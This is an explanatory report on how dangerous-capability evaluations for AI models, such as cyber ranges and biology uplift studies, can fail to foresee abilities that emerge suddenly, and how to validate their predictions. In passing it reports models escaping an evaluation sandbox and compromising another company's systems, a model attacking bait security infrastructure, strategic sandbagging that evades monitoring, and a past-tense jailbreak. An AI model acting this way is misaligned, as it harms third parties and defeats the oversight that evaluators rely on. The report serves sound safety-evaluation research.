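# Validating dangerous-capability evaluations when capabilities emerge discontinuously

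## What dangerous-capability tests are used to decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network unaided or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and government bodies run them too. The results help decide whether a company continues training a model, releases it, or limits who may use it. Most of these decisions concern a model that the testers already have. Some concern a model that does not exist yet, and the tests' usefulness for those decisions is much less clear.

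Like an ordinary benchmark, a dangerous-capability evaluation scores a model on a set of tasks, but it also has to connect that score to a path to harm. This means identifying who is attempting what, which obstacle stands in their way, and how much the model reduces it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, classes an ability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

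### One test in cybersecurity and one in biology

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build out of computers, services and security flaws. The model starts with initial access to the network and has to complete the rest of the attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a chain of 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

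AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, the fastest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and costing about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore good evidence of what the model can do on an unmonitored network, but weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a monitored one.

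Biology is harder to test, because the harm requires materials and physical work as well as text. Experimenters usually compare novices who work with a model to novices who have only the internet. In one study that CSIS cites, novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. (If one in ten of the internet-only group had succeeded, this would mean about one in three of those with a model did.) But writing a protocol is still a text task. When 153 people attempted multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed it. A trial of that size could miss a small effect, but it does show how much the result depends on how closely the test resembles the actual harm.

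Developers sort their methods by that closeness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes three methods. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts regard as a barrier to the harm. A threat simulation recreates a large part of the attack. The relative assessment takes days and is often the only one used for a modest update. Threat simulations require so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

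### From a score to a decision

Developers tie test scores to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which they commit to stronger safeguards or to holding a model back. Twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such commitments in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. The documents differ in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds, and what happens when a model crosses one. There is also no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

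OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes High from Critical ability in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model then still in development. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High. OpenAI paused every internal use of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

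On 1 September, after further testing, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, which it had earlier said it could not rule out. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attack chains in both.

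Because of the finding, OpenAI delayed the release while it strengthened the safeguards. When Astra came out on 3 September, the company limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. OpenAI also stopped some frontier training for two weeks, but that was in response to an incident it had disclosed in July. Models undergoing an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

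Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a high score triggers precautions and a low score permits a company to proceed without them, so the burden of proof falls on the low score. Developers applied this reasoning to biology in 2025, when, as Bengio and colleagues report, several released models with extra safeguards after testing failed to rule out meaningful help to novices. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because one successful break-in proves that the model can break in, but a hundred failures could have causes other than inability.

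### Ability, disposition and effort

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to raise it. Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance with prompts, tools, computing budget or extra training, and a low score means little without a serious attempt at it. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who keep versions of a model that seldom refuse requests, since an attacker could often remove the refusals anyway. AISI's decision to disable safeguards on Zero Energy follows the same logic, and on The Last Ones it let the leading models use up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words). How much effort is enough depends on which attackers are the concern and what resources they have. It also changes over time, because users discover better techniques after release. Some developers therefore allow for later improvement in the result or treat it as valid only for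 a limited period.

What a model can do is different from what it tends to do, which is called its disposition or propensity. An obedient model may be dangerous because it helps a criminal, and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much damage. Ability can also rise from one model to the next while the measured inclination to misuse it falls, as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a disposition test out of very hard hacking tasks, with the surrounding security infrastructure as bait that the model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked it in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did, although it was much better at hacking.

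### What a low score can mean

People draw three different conclusions from a low score, often without saying which.

The most modest is that this model cannot do the task. Better elicitation could overturn it, as could a more realistic test.

Another claim is that the model will not do the dangerous task. A low score on an ability test is poor support for this claim about disposition, because the model may have refused, been unable to do the task, or sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed. Researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could underperform strategically without detection in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This shows what Astra can do under pressure, but is not evidence that it held back on its own initiative.

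The boldest conclusion people draw from a model's failure at a dangerous task is that the next model will fail too. Even perfect elicitation and a perfectly candid model would not establish this, because the evidence comes from a different model. This report is about that inference from a weaker model that people can test to a stronger one that they cannot.

For some dangers, developers can wait until the stronger model exists and test that. A novice with bad intentions cannot use a model before its release, so a test shortly beforehand comes in time. Other dangers begin earlier. Thieves could steal a model during training, and a model able to act on its own could do harm inside the developer's systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cyber evaluation. Testing for an ability like that can itself cause harm, so someone has to choose the level of containment before seeing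 the score.

Developers also rely on this inference when they make routine choices about what to test. Some exempt training runs below a set amount of computing, and they typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well behind the frontier. The Forum considers that a modest gain over a predecessor may need no closer look if the new model seems far from any threshold. These choices rest on forecasts that are probably right most of the time, and they save resources, but the forecasts all assume that ability grows roughly in step with what developers already measure.

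### When the next model is a different kind of thing

Lun Wang, a staff research scientist working on Gemini at Google DeepMind as of March 2026, criticized that reliance in May 2026. Wang argues that the tests assume the next model will be a stronger version of the current one, and that they fail silently when it is not.

A dangerous-capability test can fail silently. If every model gets full marks, anyone can see that the test has stopped distinguishing between them. But if a new model acquires a way of working that the test's designers never considered, the test still returns a score, which may look reassuring. In its industry guidance, the Forum notes that a model which gains something qualitatively new, such as computer use or extended reasoning, may need a separate assessment even if it appears *less* capable on the usual benchmarks. Because benchmarks can miss a jump in capability,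 many developers also run fuller tests after a set time or a set amount of improvement, however far from dangerous the model appears.

Zero Energy supports half of Wang's case. The range registered Astra's new ability as soon as AISI ran the model, but Sol's score, a row of failed attempts, gave no indication that the next model would succeed. This pattern is a sudden gain, or emergence, which means a rise from near zero to substantial ability over a small increase in scale, training or time. It need not reflect an abrupt change inside the model, since an all-or-nothing score can hide steady progress.

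Even for a single model, scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". They give three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to measure. For example, a model may reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, a model can score well and still behave badly in use. In one study, models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around some safety training.

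Bengio and colleagues find that tests often overstate how useful a model is in practice, but they also warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Their examples compare a model's test results with how the same model performs in use. A forecast about a stronger model has to account for that difference and for the differences between the two models. They list the second difficulty separately, observing that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably".

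*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports how well models attacked real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium, and from 17% to 39% on Hard. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. Extending these trends to predict when a model will first solve one is unreliable, because the difficulty labels are a poor guide to where a model will fail. Sol did about as well on Hard as on Easy, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The gains at the lower levels suggest that the Elite success rate may not stay at zero, but they don't show when it will rise or how large a model that would take.

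Without the lower tiers, the only relevant test might be one on which every available model scores zero. If a developer then proposes to train a model ten times larger, someone has to approve or refuse before the model exists. The new model could also score zero, or it could succeed on every run, as Astra did where Sol had never succeeded. The existing scores are consistent with both outcomes, so the person deciding needs other evidence to tell which one to expect.

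## Why an ability can appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper plots test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted either rise.

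A flat curve misled experts on the Word in Context test, in which a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later beat chance with about eight times as much compute.

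These models are now several generations old. Later work has identified several causes of sudden gains, and testing a weaker model can reveal more about some than others.

### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that most of the jumps came from the scoring. It examines the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of them appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for getting closer to the correct answer. Exact string match gives 1 point if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

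In their argument, a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*ᴸ. As models grow, *p* rises smoothly, because a model's average error in predicting text (its loss) falls smoothly with scale. But *p*ᴸ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. For a five-token answer, increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of a perfect answer from 3% to 59%.

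Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing scoring but added more test questions, the smaller models that had seemed incapable scored slightly better than chance. A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a model that is right one time in a thousand from one that is never right. This is a floor effect, the loss of information when every tested model scores at or near zero.

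Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this on six of their tasks, where the probability that models gave to the correct answer improved with scale while the headline score stayed flat. But they pointed out that this improvement did not let anyone predict where the headline score would start to rise.

### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

One mistake can spoil a long cyberattack, just as it can spoil a long answer. The Last Ones, the AISI range from the previous section, has 32 steps. A model has to explore a corporate network, steal passwords, move between machines and finally copy data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps as falling into nine milestones.

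Suppose, for simplicity, that all 32 steps are equally hard, that each succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that any failure ends the attempt. Then the chance of completing the attack is the per-step success rate raised to the power of 32.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on all 32 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 71% |
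| 0.95 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 72% | under 0.001% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the error rate, but a tester who runs ten attempts at the whole task will probably see ten failures at both levels. The smaller-looking increase from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 53 percentage points to the overall success rate. The model itself has not changed abruptly in either case.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for the length of task a model can complete. If the model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the longest task it finishes half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 7 steps at *p* = 0.90, 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. Scores on a benchmark of short tasks can therefore level off near the maximum while the length of task the model can complete is still growing fast.

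They then tested this on a task that needs almost no skill. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, and asked them to look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones. Accuracy on individual turns also declined over the run, so the assumption of a constant success rate was wrong even for this simple task.

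### Correlated errors and recovery

In real tasks, success on one step often goes with success on the next. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to business software, and on each request on its own. Multiplying the separate success rates predicted that models would complete 41% of the 20-part chains, but they completed 74%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, but not everything in between. The rest is probably because a model that copes with the early parts of a given system tends to cope with the later ones.

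Correlation between steps helps a model complete long tasks. If a model gets 99% of steps right on half of its attempts and 91% on the other half, its average is 95%. At a uniform 95%, it would complete a 32-step task 19% of the time, but with this variation it would complete the task about 39% of the time. The curve rises earlier and less steeply than the simple formula implies, so someone who relied on the average would underestimate the model.

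Uneven steps can cause the opposite mistake. If a model does 31 steps at 99% and cannot do the remaining one, its average step score is 96%. The simple formula predicts that it will finish about a quarter of its attempts, but it will finish none. If its successor can do that step 90% of the time, overall success jumps to 66%, even though the average step score has risen by less than three points.

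A model's ability to recover from errors also affects how often it completes long tasks. If it repairs a fraction *r* of its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its success rate on the first try. A model with a *p* of 90% completes 3% of 32-step tasks with no recovery, 19% if it repairs half of its errors, and 72% if it repairs nine in ten. A test that recorded only first tries would show no difference between these cases.

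Weak agents seem to recover rarely. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps. At that rate, the model in the example would complete only 7% of its tasks. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, yet the agents never undid the damage. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover, but it suggests that a better model could rescue many such runs using information already available.

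How failure accumulates over a task is still uncertain. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a human. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, and the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Later analyses, including one by Ord, fitted the data better with a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out two possible explanations for this pattern. Agents may become less likely to fail as they progress, or some tasks may be easier than others, so that the attempts that have not failed by late in a task are mostly at easy tasks. Scores from many different tasks cannot distinguish these explanations.

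### When a scoring jump is also a jump in harm

A jump that disappears under a more generous scoring rule can still be a cause for concern, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. For example, a hacker who completes only 31 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones does not get the database.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to hurdling in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). As an athlete trains, the height that they can jump increases gradually, while their chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. Both measurements are correct. Height is better for predicting when the athlete will succeed, and the hurdle is what matters on the day. In the same way, progress through the steps of an attack may be the better forecast and full completion the better measure of danger. (Partial completion is not always harmless, since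 an intruder who gets halfway may come away with passwords worth selling.)

Barak adds that forecasting is harder because, for many real tasks, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler parts until someone has done it. Experts could list the steps of The Last Ones because they had built the route themselves, but they could not list in advance the steps of an attack that depends on finding an unknown flaw.

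A practical threshold of usefulness can produce the same effect outside any test. In chess, for example, the standard rating formula gives a player an expected score of 9% when rated 400 points below their opponent, rising to 91% when rated 400 points above. A player who improves steadily can therefore go from nearly always losing to nearly always winning without any sudden gain in skill.

The success rate an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. A model that succeeds 3% of the time needs about 30 attempts on average, and one that succeeds 72% of the time needs between one and two. If each failure might alert the defenders, the first model is useless and the second is a serious threat. If failures do the attacker little harm and go unnoticed, the first model may already be good enough. A drop in the price of computing could also make a model dangerous even if its ability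 stayed the same.

### Jumps that finer scoring does not remove

Some sudden gains persist even when researchers replace pass-or-fail scores with continuous ones. The clearest cases come from small networks, where researchers can observe the entire training run.

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorizing examples to learning the pattern behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial arithmetic problems. The networks memorized the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Long after they had stopped improving on the training examples, their accuracy on new problems rose from chance to perfect.

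Barak describes a related case in which a network learns parity, that is, whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even. The loss also dropped abruptly, even though it is a continuous measure. The network's weights on the relevant inputs had been growing gradually all along, so there was an early signal inside the network that didn't show in its answers. A later section covers attempts to use such signals as warnings.

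It is unclear how far grokking applies to large models. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it on images, film reviews and molecules, but only with a slightly unusual training setup, and the effect was relatively weak. Grokking proves that a network can learn suddenly, but it is much weaker evidence that a frontier model would learn to hack suddenly.

Induction heads are an example closer to real language models. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on as it processes the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ms Alvarez" and the model reaches "Ms" again, the induction head raises the probability of "Alvarez". Models acquire this simple way of learning from context within a short window of training.

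*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) looked for an outside cause and found none. The window did not match any scheduled change in the training settings, and small models trained on different text went through the same transition. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and Hill, 2024) held parts of a network fixed during training to see which mattered, and found three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the jump. This is rather like the 32-step task, except that the parts that have to work together are inside the model.

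### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in ordinary language models. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

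Continuous scoring did not remove the threshold on the exam questions. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues had made the jumps in LaMDA disappear by using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities. That score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues note that it was still no better than giving all four options equal probability. A model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, without having learned to find the right ones.

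The experiment also shows that a set of weaker models can fail to reveal a threshold. Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models on relatively little text, and all 28 scored close to chance on these four tests. The threshold became visible only in three longer training runs. A forecaster with only the 28 models would have known the exact loss of each one, but not that a loss of 2.2 was important.

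*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) provides some independent support for using loss as a common scale. In its experiments, models of different sizes learned to recall artificial sequences at about the same loss, although the smallest model departed from the pattern on one measure. Loss values can't be compared directly between developers, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues also say there is no guarantee that larger models will have further thresholds.

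### Identical training, different outcomes

Scaling curves usually have one training run at each model size, so they hide the role of chance. Each run starts with random weights and uses the training data in a random order, both set by a number called the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same training with many seeds and found that some abilities appear in only some of the runs.

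In one study, researchers trained 200 models of each size on a simple addition task, then tested them on longer numbers than any in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that succeeded and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful models grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once that share was large enough. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden gain, depending on the random seeds.

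The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric did not explain them. Capacity mattered as well as chance. Models with only one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. The success rate was zero below some minimum capacity and abruptly became positive above it. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Repeating the full training of a large language model would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset some of the final components to random values, and continued training 80 copies of each. The new training data included some questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When these questions made up 10% of the data, the copies of the smaller model split into a group scoring near 0% and a group scoring at or above the 25% expected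 from guessing. All the copies of the larger model scored around or above 25%. The two groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer in multiple-choice format, which is a modest ability and limits how far the result generalizes. Resetting a few components also makes the copies vary less than training each one from scratch would.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the substitute by using Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers trained each size from ten different seeds. The paper tested skills such as continuing a repeated list of numbers. This skill appeared at a different point in each run, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models acquired it earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes it appeared in all ten runs.

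In these runs, even a continuous measure gave almost no warning. The probability of the correct answer stayed very small until the jump, which happened between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 training steps apart. Baherwani and colleagues then inserted the attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy from just before it. This recovered most of the later performance, which means the earlier copy already had nearly everything else it needed.

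A weaker model may therefore fail a test only because its training run was unlucky. If 20% of training runs at a given size acquire an ability, a single run has an 80% chance of lacking it, and ten runs have only an 11% chance of all lacking it. Nobody trains a frontier model ten times, but a developer could train a small model that many times.

### New methods and missing models

An ability can also jump with little change in scale when someone finds a better way to train or use the model. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in a single turn when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model that reasons before it answers, completed more than 100. Sinha and colleagues also found that non-reasoning models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger did not fix this problem, but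 reasoning models did not have it.

The improvement may come from the software around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes. By the simple formula, a model working alone would need to fail less than once in a million steps to have a 50% chance of finishing. Error correction lets a much less reliable model succeed.

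Testers can try a new method on an older model, but a poor result there may not predict how well the method will work on a larger one. Wei and colleagues describe methods that help only above a certain scale. In one study, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion.

Finally, some apparent jumps come from gaps in the data. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI offered four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next. Any rise between those two sizes would look like a jump on a chart. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range may have the same cause, because the scores don't show how steep the rise between the two models was.

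### What a weaker model can reveal

The causes leave different traces in the models that come before the jump, and some leave none that a tester could use.

| Cause of the jump | Is there a usable signal in a weaker model? |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Yes: partial progress, or rare successes over many attempts |
| One missing step | Partly: success on the other steps shows which one to watch, but not when it will arrive |
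| Better recovery from errors | Yes, if testers record how often the model repairs its own mistakes |
| Abrupt learning, as in grokking and induction heads | Little or none in its answers, but possibly some in its internal workings |
| A threshold in pretraining loss | Its loss, but only after another model has shown where the threshold is |
| Variation across random seeds | The share of repeated small runs that succeed, above the minimum capacity |
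| A new training or elicitation method | Only if the method already exists and works on the weaker model |
| A practical threshold of usefulness | Yes: success rate and cost, if someone knows what level attackers need |
| A gap between tested models | Yes: models of intermediate size, or copies saved during training |

Repeated scores of zero on a dangerous task are compatible with every cause in the table, and more than one cause may apply. The exam results of Zhao and colleagues, for instance, depended on the model's size, the mix of training data and the seed. Partial scores and repeated attempts can reveal hidden progress. If they show none, the model may be far from the ability, or it may be close, like the last Pythia copy before the jump, which lacked only a few attention patterns.

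## What evidence would show that a test predicts

Partial scores, repeated attempts and batches of small training runs could each warn of a sudden gain. Before relying on one, a developer needs evidence that it warns when an ability is coming and not otherwise. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of measuring abilities and other mental traits, have worked on this kind of question for over a century. Their central term is validity, meaning how well the evidence supports a particular conclusion from a test score.

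### Content, construct and criterion validity

Content validity is how well a test's tasks cover the ability the test is meant to measure. A hacking test made up only of questions about known software flaws has poor content validity, because a real attacker also has to move between machines. Experts can judge content validity by reading the tasks, without testing any model.

Construct validity is the degree to which scores reflect the intended ability rather than, say, familiarity with the question format. Researchers can't observe an ability like reasoning directly, so they look at patterns among scores. If two mathematics tests both measure mathematical skill, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography test.

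Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what construct validity requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Cronbach and Meehl defined an ability by its expected relations to other abilities and to test results. Messick and Kane asked whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Borsboom held that the ability must exist and cause the scores. Freiesleben prefers the first account for language models, but Messick and Kane's account has an advantage for forecasting, because it judges validity for a particular use of the score.

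Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with a separately measured outcome, the criterion. It is called concurrent validity when the criterion is available at the same time as the score, and predictive validity when the criterion comes later. A university entrance exam has predictive validity if applicants who score higher go on to get better degrees.

Decisions about future models need predictive validity, which other kinds of validity do not guarantee. A test could cover hacking thoroughly and measure it accurately, yet correctly score every current model at zero. A number can also predict an ability without measuring it. For example, once Du and colleagues had found a threshold at a pretraining loss of about 2.2, they could use loss to tell which of their models would do better than guessing on exams.

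Evidence for even the more basic kinds of validity is often missing. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that in Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The Frontier Model Forum calls an assessment's findings valid if its tests accurately measure the abilities in question and provide reliable evidence about potential risks. A developer could meet that standard for the model under test without learning anything about the next model.

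### Predicting high scores from low ones

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, comes closer to testing prediction. It uses the public scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

Kearns starts from two existing ways of reducing many scores to a few underlying abilities. Social scientists use the latent factor model, *x* = *Lf* + *e*. Here *x* is an AI model's scores, *f* its levels of a few hidden abilities, *L* how much each task depends on each ability, and *e* the error specific to each task. This approach leaves out the AI model's size. Computer scientists use observational scaling laws, which compress the scores into a few components and relate those to size, but do not account for task-specific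 error. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model keeps the error term and allows the hidden abilities to depend on size. It also assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve.

In the ordinary factor model, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that this apparent general ability mostly reflected size. In the new model, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. However, the shares were almost the same (41%, 37% and 14%) in a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size, so the curve probably did more than size to split up the general factor.

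To test prediction, Kearns withheld one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the lowest 80% of scores on the withheld task to work out how they related to those abilities, then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's method beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

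In this design, the prediction is fitted to low scores and tested on high ones, as a safety forecast would be. But the strong models already existed, and the prediction used their results on the other 18 tasks, so the study only filled in a missing score. A developer deciding whether to train a model has no scores for it.

### A score, a criterion and a rule

The inference that such a developer needs has three parts. Let *x* be the weaker model's test score, and let *y* be the criterion, which is the dangerous ability as someone later measures it in the stronger model. A rule *f* links them. It also takes into account the gap between the models, *g*, which could be the ratio of their effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The forecast is

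*ŷ* = *f*(*x*, *g*).

For example, *x* might be the share of an attack's steps that the current model completes, *g* a tenfold increase in compute, and *y* the next model's success rate at complete attacks on a different network. If the ability becomes dangerous at a success rate of *c*, the developer issues a warning when the predicted rate *ŷ* is at least *c*, and the next model has the dangerous ability when the actual rate *y* is at least *c*.

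| Measure of the rule | Definition |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Of the cases in which the ability arrived, the share with no earlier warning |
| False-alarm rate | Of the cases in which it did not arrive, the share with a warning |
| Lead time | The time, compute or training steps between the warning and the arrival |
| Error by gap | The average difference between *ŷ* and *y* at each value of *g* |

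A rule that always raises a warning never misses a danger, but it does badly on false alarms. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to label records of AI agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Its main score gives no direct credit for recognizing safe behaviour, so answering "unsafe" every time earned 0.690, a higher score than five of the 21 models tested. Warnings of financial crashes can have a milder form of the same problem. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, rising price variability preceded every known crash, but it also occurred seven times without one.

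Lead time matters because a rule can rank cases perfectly even if it only detects each capability as it arrives. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) compared two rules for predicting when small language models would develop induction heads, the copying components described in the previous section. Both ranked the training runs equally well, but one gave a median of 975 training steps' notice and the other gave 50. A frontier developer can judge whether a lead time is long enough by comparing it with the time it takes to build safeguards.

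The developer has to know the rule's error for upgrades as large as the one it will apply the rule to. A rule that works when compute doubles may fail when compute grows tenfold, and a record of only small upgrades would not show this.

The reliability of a warning, or of its absence, also depends on how often new models gain the ability. Suppose a rule misses 10% of the models that gain it and raises false alarms for 10% of those that don't. If 5% of new models gain the ability, about a third of the warnings will be correct, and fewer than 1% of the models without a warning will have it. If half of new models gain the ability, 10% of the models without a warning will have it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, nobody knows how often new models will gain it.

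### Four kinds of evidence

A forecast is most convincing if its maker registers it before anyone tests the stronger model. The record should fix the rule, the danger level, the amount of elicitation and the criterion, because changing any of them afterwards could rescue a failed forecast. One of Zhu's registered hypotheses, for example, was that adjusting for release date would lower a general factor's share of the variation by at least 15 percentage points. The drop was 14.9 points, so Zhu reported a failure. Counting each base model once, instead of each of its settings separately, would have given a drop of 24.1 points and a pass.

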